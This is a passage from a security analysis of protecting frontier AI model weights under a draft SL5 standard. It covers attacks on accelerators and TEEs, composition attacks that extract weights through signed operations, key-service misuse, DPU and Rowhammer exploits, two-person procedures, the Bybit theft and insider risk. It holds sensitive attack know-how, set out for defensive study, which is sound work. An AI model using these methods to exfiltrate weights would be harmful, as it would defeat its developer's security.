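In a server, the main processor and the accelerators could both hold readable weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for accelerators that support confidential computing. In the first, only the accelerator can get the decryption key, and the main processor passes along encrypted data that it can't read. In the second, a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the accelerator, and sends them over.

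The second design has a larger trusted computing base because a flaw in either TEE exposes the weights. For example, if an attacker had a 5 percent chance of breaking each TEE independently, the chance of breaking at least one would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent.

A cheaper arrangement attaches an accelerator without such features to the processor's TEE. Data then travels unencrypted between the two chips, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the result "not airtight".

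Thiergart and colleagues want the first design for SL5, which fits their rule that the accelerator controls access to its own memory. They also say that accelerators sharing a model should check each other's identity without relying on the host. They found that current products don't meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a TEE in the main processor.

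Nvidia's documentation supports this finding. In the company's zero-trust design, the hardware root of trust is processor TEEs "paired with" its Hopper or Blackwell accelerators. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) also describes a single protected domain that spans the processor and the accelerator.

The newer Rubin platform extends this approach. In its technical description, Nvidia says Rubin has the first TEE to cover a whole rack. The same document lists confidential computing as supported on Rubin's main processor, Vera, but not available on the older Grace. By that account, racks that combine Blackwell accelerators with Grace have no processor TEE. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes a company representative who credits the rack-wide TEE to Vera's new confidential computing feature.

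This is an improvement, but Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to be secure even if the processor isn't, and Rubin brings the two closer together. The Vera processor and the Rubin accelerators share one address space, so a program can treat their memories as a single pool. Hardware can still restrict access within the pool, so a program on the processor can't necessarily read the weights. But Nvidia describes the processor as part of the region protected by the rack-wide TEE, so a compromise of the processor's TEE would probably still expose the weights.

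Links between accelerators are another weak point. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to encrypt everything that passes over them. According to Nvidia's documentation, a multi-accelerator mode called PPCIE removes encryption from NVLink, the fast link between accelerators, to improve performance. VentureBeat reports that Rubin encrypts every link across the rack's 72 accelerators and 36 processors. If so, buyers no longer have to choose between speed and encrypted links within the rack, though the encryption keys still depend on the chips' firmware.

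Jain and colleagues say that most models run without confidential computing, which they estimate adds roughly 10 to 20 percent to the response time.

### Composition attacks

Even if the accelerator keeps the host out of its memory, the host still sends it commands. Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to check a signature on every operation before running it, so the attacker can't introduce a new operation that copies out the weights. But the attacker may be able to get the same result through a composition attack, which runs approved operations in an unusual order.

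In a simplified example, part of a model is a table of weights W, which turns a list of numbers x into another list, y = Wx. The host may request two operations, both of them necessary. It can multiply a list by W, and it can export a result. In normal use, the result of the multiplication goes on to the next layer, and the host requests an export only after the last layer, when the result is an answer.

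An attacker could instead export the result right after the first multiplication. If x is 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, then y is the first column of W. A table with 8,192 columns would take 8,192 such requests, and every operation in them would have a valid signature. Encrypting the exported result doesn't help if the attacker is also the customer it's encrypted for.

Thiergart and colleagues say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent such attacks, and suggest two remedies. The first is to approve whole sequences of operations instead of single ones. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that excludes the main processor from the trusted computing base, the accelerator's firmware checks that tasks run in the approved order. An early export would break that order, so the accelerator would reject it. But if an update can replace the firmware, this remedy belongs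 in the software group.

The second remedy is to give the host fewer operations to combine. A kernel is a program that runs on an accelerator, and a fused kernel does the work of several without returning intermediate results. If one kernel did all the computation from the prompt to the next token, the attacker would have nowhere to insert an export.

In practice there will be more than one kernel, and someone has to verify that no combination of them leaks. With 50 kernels, there are 50^10, or about 10^17, sequences of ten steps, far too many to test one by one, compared with 59,049 for three kernels. Developers can use fused kernels without waiting for a chip maker to change its designs, but Thiergart and colleagues expect them to be more complicated to write.

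They also leave open whether either remedy is practical for all the work that needs direct access to the weights. Serving a finished model suits a fixed sequence well because it repeats the same steps for every token. Interpretability research, which examines a model's inner workings, is much harder to fit because it depends on exporting results from the middle of the model.

Neither remedy stops an attacker who takes over the inference server inside the TEE from hiding pieces of the weights in the model's answers. The cap on outbound data limits how fast the weights can leak this way.

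### Keys that can't leave but can still be used

A good key service, like an accelerator's secure element, stops attackers from copying its keys but not from misusing them. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a thief then needs permission to use the key instead of knowledge of the key itself.

An attacker can often get permission to use the key easily. The paper gives the example of an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy that controls who may use the key, and asks the service to decrypt the weights. The attacker gets the model even though the key never leaves the service.

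Watching the key service for unusual use may not help much, because large files usually have one key that encrypts the weights and a second, held by the service, that encrypts the first. An attacker therefore needs only one request to get the 32-byte key to the whole file. If the service instead had to decrypt the weights itself, one megabyte per request, a terabyte would take a million requests, and a fixed circuit could limit how many the service answers in a day.

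Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when the model has to load. If connecting it requires a person to plug in a cable, software can't connect it. The key can then be used only while someone has the service connected, although an attacker who has compromised the service can wait for the next connection.

Thiergart and colleagues require encryption devices called inline network encryptors between sites, and these have a similar limit. Their cryptography needs US government validation (FIPS 140-3, at level 3 or higher), and they protect the traffic from anyone who taps the line. But they encrypt and forward whatever they receive, including stolen weights that a compromised server at one site sends to a compromised server at the other.

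### Attacks from the devices around the processor

A server contains other small computers that can reach the server's memory, including the management controller and the data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a network card with its own processor and operating system that handles networking and security tasks for the server. Nvidia sells DPUs under the name BlueField.

In October 2026, Scripps News carried a CNN report on an attack through these devices, which the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated on an Nvidia platform. The attacker needs network access to a DPU or management controller, and certain security settings must be off. From the DPU, the researchers could read and change code and data in the server's memory in less than a minute. They altered a model's weights so that it greatly overstated the likelihood of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on the tampered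 system told a user with chest pain to stay at home.

The researchers changed a model and didn't report stealing one, but a thief would need the same ability to read memory. Nvidia replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. Two outside experts consulted by CNN found the work credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attack was fundamentally the same as others in which a device reads memory directly.

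Nvidia's reply is reasonable for an operator whose host software is sound. But when all the software is compromised, the attacker can switch off the protections if the host's software or startup settings control them. A TEE that encrypts its memory should do better, since a DPU reading that memory from outside would get only encrypted data.

These small computers also have flaws. In the 2026 conference talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov described how to bypass the startup checks on Nvidia's BlueField-3 and then attack the host's memory from it. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in management controller firmware and wrote nine working exploits.

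The flaws are also widespread. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that the security researcher HD Moore disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in management controllers across eight vendors, most of them unpatched. Someone on a company's internal network could already get into about 12 percent of the controllers there without cracking a password, and the new flaws raised that share to about a third. According to the CNN report, the same flaws offer a way into the systems that Eclypsium attacked.

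Nvidia says that attackers who compromise a host can't tamper with or bypass the security policies that BlueField enforces. That may well be true, and Eclypsium's result doesn't contradict it, because Eclypsium attacked in the other direction, from the DPU to the host. Moving security work to a separate chip protects that work from the host's software but adds the DPU's own software to the trusted computing base.

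The DPU's role is also growing. In Nvidia's Rubin racks, it can manage and set up the network cards that connect the accelerators. This gives the operator a single point of control that the host can't reach, but an attacker who compromises the DPU may be able to control those cards too.

### When the hardware itself misbehaves

A hardware guarantee depends on the circuits behaving as designed, and software can sometimes make them misbehave. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses memory in a way that changes the contents of neighbouring cells it has no permission to touch. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, describes work at the University of North Carolina and Georgia Tech in which an attacker used such errors to gain free access to both the graphics card's memory and the main memory, without needing to be near the computer.

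Nvidia had recommended error correction as a defense against earlier attacks of this kind, but it only slowed the new one down. So far the attack works on two cards, the RTX 3060 and the A6000, which use a different type of memory from the accelerators that run frontier models. It isn't evidence that those accelerators have the same weakness, and nobody has reported such an attack outside the laboratory. It does show that whether software can change a circuit depends on the particular chip and has to be tested.

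Most attacks on the hardware require physical access to the machine. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three such attacks on processor TEEs, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a device placed between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM's device cost about $50, and the other two teams put theirs at under $1,000.

| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Reply |
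|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Protected memory on Intel's SGX, and false attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD: physical attacks are out of scope |
| WireTap | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | An attestation key from Intel's SGX | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to a server with newer DDR5 memory | Keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, in some cases attestation keys | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

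The vendors' replies are consistent with what they promised. Thiergart and colleagues also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. But RAND wants TEEs at SL4 and SL5 to protect against these attacks, so a developer can't meet that requirement just by buying a processor with a TEE.

Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading one server's memory. With the key, an attacker can sign a report claiming that an ordinary computer is a genuine TEE running approved code. A key service that accepts the report will send that computer the decryption key for the weights. TEE.fail showed that forged reports can also undermine confidential computing on Nvidia's accelerators, because the accelerator depends on the processor's TEE.

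If the key service accepts any genuine chip of the right type, an attacker can buy one, extract its key off-site and use that key to request the weights. A developer can prevent this by keeping a list of the identities of chips in its own racks and accepting only those. The attacker then needs access to one of those machines, although the list must still be protected from compromised software.

Accelerators are probably harder to attack this way because their memory is inside the same package as the chip, leaving no slot where someone could insert a device. The memory isn't encrypted, though, so anyone who manages to probe the package can read the weights. Vera's main memory, by contrast, comes on replaceable modules, so it's worth testing whether it resists this kind of attack before relying on Rubin's rack-wide TEE.

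Settings that the factory burns into a chip also hold only against software attacks. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes a researcher, known as Kate, who says she rewrote permanently locked settings on an older Nvidia chip, increasing the card's usable memory from 8 gigabytes to 80. She reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board she used, which suggests that such work no longer needs an experienced electronics engineer. This is one person's result, and she didn't attack a TEE, but accelerators often keep their identity keys in fuses, the same kind of one-time settings.

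*BarraCUDA* (2025) makes a similar point about small devices that customers own. Its attack recovers the weights of image-recognition networks from Nvidia Jetson devices when the attacker has full physical control of the device.

Hardware isolation therefore depends on physical control of the machine. Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection wherever readable data exists in an accelerator. This protection may include erasing the data when someone interferes. They also place the machines in Red Zones, where nobody may be alone.

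The makers of current TEEs don't promise protection against someone with physical access to the machine, which is a problem for one of the main uses of confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a model owner could run its model in a cloud provider's data centre, or even on a customer's premises, without having to trust the people there, but those people have physical access. A developer that rents its servers therefore still relies on the provider's guards, locks and staff.

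## Which human procedures work when the screens cannot be trusted?

A guard who checks visitors against a list on a tablet will admit anyone whose name an attacker adds to the list. Compromising the software doesn't help the attacker if the guard instead admits only staff they know by sight.

In some procedures, people handle physical objects, such as keys, safes, cables, drives and doors. In others, they respond to what a computer displays, such as a request waiting for approval, a page of code or an alarm. If the display is false, people can follow the second kind of procedure correctly and still approve a theft. The trusted computing base of that kind of procedure therefore includes the screen and every program that affects what it shows.

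| Procedure | What the person acts on | What remains under total software compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug the outbound cable every evening | A cable | The full guarantee |
| Count the drives that leave | Drives | The count, but not the contents |
| Walk past every door and check its seal | Doors and seals | The full guarantee |
| Approve an export request on a web page | A display | Nothing, because the attacker writes the page |
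| Review code before it runs near the weights | A display | Nothing, because the servers can run different code |
| Respond to an intrusion alarm | An alert | Nothing, if the attacker silences it |

The SL5 draft relies on both kinds. In it, Thiergart and colleagues call for guards to respond to a Red Zone alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, and within 15 if it's in approved containers. Both time limits start only when an alarm reaches the guards. The draft also has people review incoming data that automated screening has quarantined, but an attacker who controls the screening program can stop it from quarantining anything.

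### Two ways to require two people

Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve operations on protected models and their keys, at least one of them a custodian from the highest personnel tier. They accept either an approval workflow or split knowledge of a key as ways to do this.

An attacker who controls the program behind a two-person approval workflow can forge both approvals. The attacker can't do this if each person signs on their own hardware device and fixed hardware checks the signatures. But the attacker can still show both people a harmless request and get them to sign a different one.

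Split knowledge divides a secret that can stay off computers among several people. To split a 256-bit key K between two people, a device picks a random 256-bit number A for one person and gives the other B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. Either number alone reveals nothing about K, because all 2^256 keys remain possible. For larger groups, a device can hide K in a curve such as f(x) = K + ax + bx², with random a and b, and give each person one point on it. The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Any three points determine the curve and therefore reveal K, but two reveal nothing about it.

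If a key is split into parts that stay on paper or smart cards in separate safes, an attacker who controls all the software can't use the key until enough people bring their parts. What the attacker can do then depends on where those people combine the parts.

| Arrangement | Before the two people act | After they act |
|---|---|---|
| Approval workflow | The attacker can forge both approvals | The same |
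| Signatures from personal devices, checked by fixed hardware | The attacker can do nothing | The attacker can get real signatures for a false request |
| Split key, joined on an ordinary computer | The attacker can do nothing | The attacker copies the key and no longer needs them |
| Split key, joined inside a device that never releases it | The attacker can do nothing | The attacker can have the device process a different file while it is unlocked |
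| Two padlocks on a switch that connects a slow line | The attacker can do nothing | The attacker can use the line, at its fixed speed, until they disconnect it |

Split knowledge controls when somebody can use a key, but not what they use it for. The padlocked switch is better because the two people can understand what they are authorising without a computer: a connection of known capacity for as long as they stand there.

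### The Bybit theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large amount of Ether in a cold (offline) wallet, and moving it required signatures from at least three people. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. They had actually signed over control of the cold wallet, and the thieves took 401,347 Ether, worth about $1.5 billion. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

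The signers used a website run by Safe, whose software collects signatures for shared wallets. According to Safe's statement in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the attackers took over a Safe developer's laptop and used stolen login sessions to get around multi-factor authentication. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that, according to the security firm Sygnia, the attackers altered a file in Safe's cloud storage, which the signers' browsers loaded as part of the website. Sygnia found the altered code on every computer that had initiated or signed the transaction, but no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems. The code acted only on transactions from two addresses, one of them Bybit's. The attackers put clean files back two minutes after the theft.

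Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out what the signers probably saw. The website most likely showed the intended transfer throughout, because the altered page swapped the transaction just before each signature and then restored the original details. The signers' hardware wallets, small devices that hold the signing keys, received the altered version. A device with a suitable screen would have shown a different destination and a 1 instead of a 0 in one field. The 1 made Bybit's wallet run another program, with control over the wallet's contents, instead of simply sending money. The rest was a long string of characters that no person can read, and Bybit had legitimately approved a similar-looking transaction in January.

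Some hardware wallets can't display even that much, so their owners have to sign blind. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* (Communications of the ACM), Andrew Fierman of the analysis firm Chainalysis says the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. That may be true, but to catch the problem they would have had to notice one digit and an unfamiliar address.

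The cryptography worked as designed, and every signature was genuine. Requiring three people added little protection because all three relied on the same web page. The attackers needed only one file on another company's website, which is far less than total software compromise.

A second human check failed earlier. Safe had several rules requiring a colleague to check each change to its product, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. The attackers probably got past these checks by changing the published copy rather than the source code that reviewers check. That fits Safe's statement that its source code was not compromised.

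Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that could only make ordinary transfers, because a signing device can show those in readable form. The same approach would help protect model weights. If a device can authorise only simple requests such as "connect line 2 for one hour" or "decrypt the model inside rack 14", two people can read the whole request on its screen. The device's own code must be permanent, because otherwise its screen can't be trusted either.

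### The signing ceremony for the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. The DNSSEC extension adds digital signatures so that a computer can recognise a forged answer, and the chain of signatures starts from one root key. The private half of that key is stored in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs data without releasing the key. As NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* explains, this HSM has no network connection, so people must periodically gather around it to make new signatures.

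IANA, the organisation that manages the root, normally holds a ceremony four times a year. The main steps are:

1. The ceremony administrator enters the building through a series of barriers. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), the administrator may pass the first three alone but needs a witness in the ceremony room and the safe room.
2. Staff open two safes, one for the equipment and one for the credentials. Different people know the two combinations.
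3. Volunteers called Crypto Officers collect smart cards from deposit boxes in the credentials safe. Each box needs the administrator's key and the officer's own.
4. The participants check the equipment's sealed bags and set up the HSM and a laptop, which has no hard disk and starts from a DVD.
5. A USB drive brings in the list of keys to sign, prepared by Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The laptop displays a fingerprint of the list, and a Verisign representative reads out the fingerprint from a separate record for everyone to compare.
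6. The officers insert their cards to activate the HSM. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of seven officers, chosen from separate organisations with no affiliation to Verisign, to ICANN (the non-profit responsible for the root) or to PTI (the ICANN affiliate that runs IANA).
7. The HSM signs the list, the signatures leave on a USB drive, and the participants seal the equipment in new bags. Cameras record everything, and IANA publishes the recording.

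An attacker who wants to misuse the key this way has to corrupt or coerce three officers from different organisations, as well as the staff who control the rooms and safes. An attacker who wants to block a ceremony by keeping officers away has to stop five of the seven from attending.

Several steps still depend on a device. The officers see the fingerprint on the laptop's screen, so malicious code on the DVD could display the right fingerprint and send the HSM a different list. The participants can check the DVD against a published value, but they need a computer for that too. They also can't inspect the HSM's firmware, and electronic systems control some of the doors.

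IANA publishes the signatures afterwards, so anyone can verify them on their own machine. This check would miss an extra, secret signature, but that signature would have to leave the room on one of a few drives. A developer could copy the safes, the sealed equipment and the outside officers, but not the public check, since it can't publish its weights. It would also struggle to hold such a ceremony for every routine operation. A quarterly ceremony might suit keys that protect backups or approve new firmware.

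IANA had to relax the procedure in April 2020, when the pandemic stopped travel. Officers mailed their deposit-box keys to the staff and watched the ceremony over the internet, so they had to trust a video instead of seeing the equipment for themselves.

### Drives in transit

The encrypted drives that carry large transfers out of the enclave need as much protection as unencrypted drives, because a compromised server can leak their keys.

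Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2017) describes a way to track equipment using little more than paper. The HSM, laptop and DVD stay in numbered, tamper-evident bags. The administrator reads out each number while a witness compares it with the written record of the previous ceremony at that site. The same check could work for couriered drives. One person at the destination would read out the bag's number, and another would compare it with a paper copy that travelled separately.

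Checking the drive's sealed bag on arrival shows whether anyone swapped or opened it on the way, unless the thief can open and reseal it without leaving a trace. The check doesn't limit what a compromised server can put on the drive. Any limit on drive size should rely on the maker's stated capacity for a sealed, inspected product, because the capacity a drive reports to a computer comes from its own firmware, which may be compromised.

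Incoming drives also need a rule, because a drive that brings code into the enclave can carry weights out when it leaves. Keeping every incoming drive inside until two people have watched it go through a shredder prevents this.

### Triton and the key left in the wrong position

Physical controls can also fail because people don't operate them properly. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which are computers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. Each controller, a Schneider Electric Triconex, has a switch that turns with a physical key. The controller is supposed to refuse new programs when the switch is set to "run", and it accepts them when the switch is set to "program".

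Somebody had left the controllers' key in the program position, so the attackers could load malicious code, later named Triton, over the network. A fault during the intrusion made the controllers shut down the plant, which led to the attack's discovery.

Turning the key back afterwards wouldn't have been enough, because Triton could install code in the controller's memory that accepted the attackers' commands in any key position. This was possible because the controller's firmware reads the switch and determines its effect. By the test used for the other controls, such a switch is a software control. A switch that physically disconnects the circuit for writing to memory would work even if the firmware had been altered, provided that somebody checks its position. That person should look at the key itself, since a status page would again depend on software.

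### How often the second person catches a mistake

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, a standard reference on human error, gives the chance that a checker misses another person's mistake in a routine task as about 10 percent with a written checklist and 20 percent without one. If the checker is the other member of a two-person team, the figure is 50 percent. These figures are mostly expert estimates and concern accidental errors.

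The handbook also gives formulas for checkers who influence each other. Suppose each of three approvers would miss a bad request 10 percent of the time. If they judge independently, all three miss one bad request in a thousand. If they depend strongly on one another, each approver after the first has a (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55 percent, chance of missing a request that the previous one missed. All three then miss 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 3 percent, of bad requests, thirty times as many. If all three look at the same false page, as at Bybit, the screen may show no mistake for them to catch.

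Johanna Westbrook and colleagues measured this kind of dependence between checkers at an Australian children's hospital, in a study published in 2021. They observed nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine, and hospital rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of them. The second nurse did the check about 94 percent of the time, but independently in only 1 percent of cases. In the rest, the first nurse had already shared information that could influence the check. The required checks were not associated with significantly fewer errors.

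A check can therefore have high compliance and still do very little. The root key ceremony avoids part of this problem because the Verisign representative brings the fingerprint from a separate record. Before looking at any request, the approver of a weight transfer could likewise write down which transfer the team had agreed on in person. None of these figures measures how often a second person stops a deliberate thief, who can choose a tired partner or wait for a busy night.

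Watching a room is tiring too. If the two-person rule for Red Zones means round-the-clock staffing, each zone needs two people for 168 hours a week, or 336 hours in total. That takes at least nine full-time staff at 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Most of their shifts will be uneventful, which makes it easy to stop paying attention.

### Insiders and escorts

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Over about a year, he had copied material from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so that he appeared to be at work.

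Ding took documents rather than weights, and documents are small enough to pass through any usable cap on outbound data, so the more useful detail here is his badge. The badge reader recorded it arriving when Ding himself was absent, and anyone relying on the log would have believed he was there. A guard who compared faces with the photographs printed on the badges would have noticed, whatever the log showed.

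A two-person rule makes theft harder for someone acting alone. It also helps a person under threat, who can truthfully tell a blackmailer that the job takes two people. Its weakness is collusion. NIST suggests rotating the people who share these duties, which makes it harder for two colleagues to build enough trust to plan a theft. But if a state has already placed two agents on the staff, rotation could eventually pair them.

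Suppose 2 of 50 custodians are an attacker's agents, and a randomly chosen pair works each of three daily shifts. The agents have a 1 in 1,225 chance (2/50 × 1/49) of being paired on a given shift. Over the 1,095 shifts in a year, their chance of working together at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/1,225)^1,095, or about 59 percent. If everyone instead had a permanent, randomly assigned partner, the agents would have a 1 in 49 chance, about 2 percent, of being partners. A developer could get some of the benefits of both rotation and fixed pairs by recruiting two groups separately and rotating the pairs, always with one person from each group. Two agents in the same group would then never work together.

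Vendors and technicians need escorts. The SL5 draft requires anyone below the top personnel tier to stay with a top-tier employee throughout a visit, and requires someone to log what the visitor does. An escort can see a technician open a rack or plug in a cable, but can't tell from a laptop's screen what the technician's commands are doing. The escort also has to know the equipment well enough to recognise a part that doesn't belong.

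### Data centre staff and Anthropic's policy

A developer that rents servers depends on people it didn't hire. In late 2025, this led to a public dispute about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Under the version then in force, Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, among others, but not against "sophisticated insiders". It defined these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

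A critic pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their own data centres. He argued that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, its staff could get physical access to the servers, alter the access logs and extract the weights. He estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three would think such an attempt worth the risk within a year. He also argued that "insiders" in Anthropic's policy means the company's own employees, so the policy covered this attack and Anthropic was probably in breach of it.

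Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company's protections applied to every deployment, including those in the cloud. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Another employee first called the scenario out of scope, then explained that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights. He didn't know all the details, but his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against partners' staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation. He said he would push for clearer wording.

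Amazon's Nitro System gives Amazon's staff no way to log in and read customers' data, and an outside review supported this claim. It protects well against a technician with a stolen password, but less well against a team with measuring equipment and several days of undisturbed access, because Nitro's isolation relies on a hypervisor and the makers of today's trusted execution environments (TEEs) exclude physical attacks from their promises.

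The critic's reading of the wording is more natural, and the employees' different explanations suggest that the text was unclear. Outsiders can't settle the security question because the providers' arrangements are secret. A two-person rule wouldn't help much if both people worked for the provider, since one manager could give orders to both. IANA chooses key holders from outside the organisations that run the system. The equivalent here would be to require an employee of the developer to be present whenever someone opens a rack that holds the developer's weights.

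### Vetting custodians without a government

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and critical systems. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances.

| Level | Added vetting | Added obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Baseline checks | Standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
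| SenL-3 | Deeper checks than the lower levels | Report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and references | Acknowledge two-person rules, give notice of travel |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | The same kinds of interviews | Follow custodian protocols, accept restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also monitors staff continuously, most closely at SenL-5. Much of that monitoring runs on computers, so it would fail if all the software were compromised. The interviews would still work, as long as the interviewers don't rely on altered records.

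A private company vetting a candidate can use only the sources the law lets it see. It can't search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign service, and a well-prepared agent may have an honest career, real references and no criminal record. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is "inherently limited" and give this as a reason for requiring two people. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough against the most capable states, or whether developers need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

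Government vetting would probably catch more agents because it can draw on more information, but foreign states have recruited people who held full clearances. It would also narrow the pool of staff, and the draft has no method yet for screening non-US citizens or employees in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. Laws in California and Illinois may also limit the monitoring, which matters because the draft's example of a remote office on the protected network is San Francisco.

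## Which controls in published standards survive the test?

Thiergart and colleagues based the SL5 draft on the NIST catalogue. For each of 43 controls, nearly all from that catalogue, they repeat the general wording and add guidance for a developer that expects attacks by the most capable states. The table shows how this report sorts 20 of the 43.

"Depends" means that the draft's wording allows both a version of the control that survives and one that doesn't. The last column gives the condition for survival or, if the control fails, any remaining protection. Firmware counts as hostile if an update can replace it.

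| Control | Guarantee | Group | Under total software compromise | What it then depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-7, no external connections | No link joins the SL5 network to an outside one | Physics or software | Depends | Private cables between sites, and nobody adding another |
| SC-7(10), bandwidth cap | Data leaves a weight enclave no faster than a set rate | Physics or software | Depends | A line that can't go faster |
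| SC-7(21), separate enclaves | No cable directly joins two weight enclaves | Physics | Holds | Nobody adding a cable |
| SC-8(1), link encryption | Nobody who taps a line between sites can read the traffic | Software | Fails | Guarded cable routes |
| SC-8(5), protected cable runs | A hardened pipe keeps people away from the enclave's outside cables | Physics | Holds | Staff who inspect the route, since the alarm may stay silent |
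| SC-15(3), no wireless devices | No equipment in a Red Zone has a working radio | Physics or software | Depends | Staff removing the radios instead of switching them off |
| PE-19(1), emanations | Stray signals are too weak to use outside | Physics | Holds | Enough shielding, and closed doors |
| SC-28(3), key storage | The host can't copy an accelerator's keys | Hardware or software | Depends | Permanent code in the key store |
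| SC-49, accelerator separation | The host can't read an accelerator's protected memory | Software | Fails | The cap on outbound data |
| IA-3, attestation | An accelerator proves which code it loaded | Hardware or software | Depends | Permanent code that measures everything the chip loads |
| SI-7(10), signed firmware | An accelerator installs only firmware that its manufacturer signed | Hardware | Holds | Permanent startup code, and a signing key that stays secret |
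| SI-7(15), signed code | An accelerator runs only signed programs | Software | Fails | The cap on outbound data |
| SR-9, tamper protection | Opening an accelerator doesn't expose readable data | Hardware or software | Depends | A circuit that erases the data without help from firmware |
| CM-7(5), allowed software only | Only approved programs run in an enclave | Software | Fails | The cap on outbound data |
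| AC-4(15), content screening | Harmful data stays outside | Software | Fails | Nothing |
| AC-4(9), human review | People stop harmful data that the screening flagged | Software | Fails | Nothing |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | One person can't use the weights or their keys alone | Procedure or software | Depends | Key parts that stay off computers |
| PE-2(3), escorts | Nobody is alone in a Red Zone | Procedure | Holds | Staff who know each other by sight and don't collude |
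| PE-3(8), interlocking doors | Nobody can follow another person in | Procedure or software | Depends | A guard who works the doors by hand |
| PM-12, insider monitoring | The developer notices suspicious behaviour by staff | Software | Fails | Colleagues who report what they see |

Five controls hold, seven fail, and eight depend on how the developer builds them. Three of the five that hold rely on physics.

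A smaller share of controls would probably survive in a complete SL5 standard than in the draft. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues intend to add most of the controls from existing high-security baselines for government systems, and many of those controls concern logins, settings and logs.

Of the 23 controls missing from the table, 16 deal with purchasing, suppliers and staff, and ten of those mostly refer the reader to SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk. These controls are carried out before the machines run. For example, hostile software in the data centre can't undo an X-ray inspection done before a circuit board arrived. But the inspection only makes it more likely that the board is genuine, and doesn't guarantee that the weights are protected.

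### Where the wording decides the result

The bandwidth cap is the most important control marked "depends" in the table, because three of the failed controls rely on it as a backup. The draft's two names for it, "physical bandwidth limitation" and "hardware-enforced rate limiting", could refer to either a slow line, which survives the test, or a switch chip with an adjustable rate, which fails it.

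NIST's discussion of SC-7(10) suggests even weaker measures, such as analysing traffic patterns, looking for hidden messages and rebuilding packet headers, all of which software usually does. A company can therefore comply with SC-7(10) without having a cap.

The same control requires exfiltration tests, at intervals that each organisation chooses. A developer could use one to check whether its cap is enforced by software, by giving the testers administrator access to every computer and network switch on the boundary and asking them to exceed the cap. If they succeed by changing a setting, the cap is enforced by software.

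SC-7 raises a similar problem. Two buildings on one campus can be connected by a private cable, so no program can send data anywhere else over it. Sites in different cities may have to connect through a telecom company's network. The encryption devices at each end then control where the traffic goes, and a compromised device could send it to an outsider.

Thiergart and colleagues note that government contractors can get encryption devices with a stricter certificate, NSA Type 1, and leave open whether SL5 needs it. Stricter certification makes a flaw less likely, but the device still belongs in the software group if an update can replace its firmware.

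### One program beneath several controls

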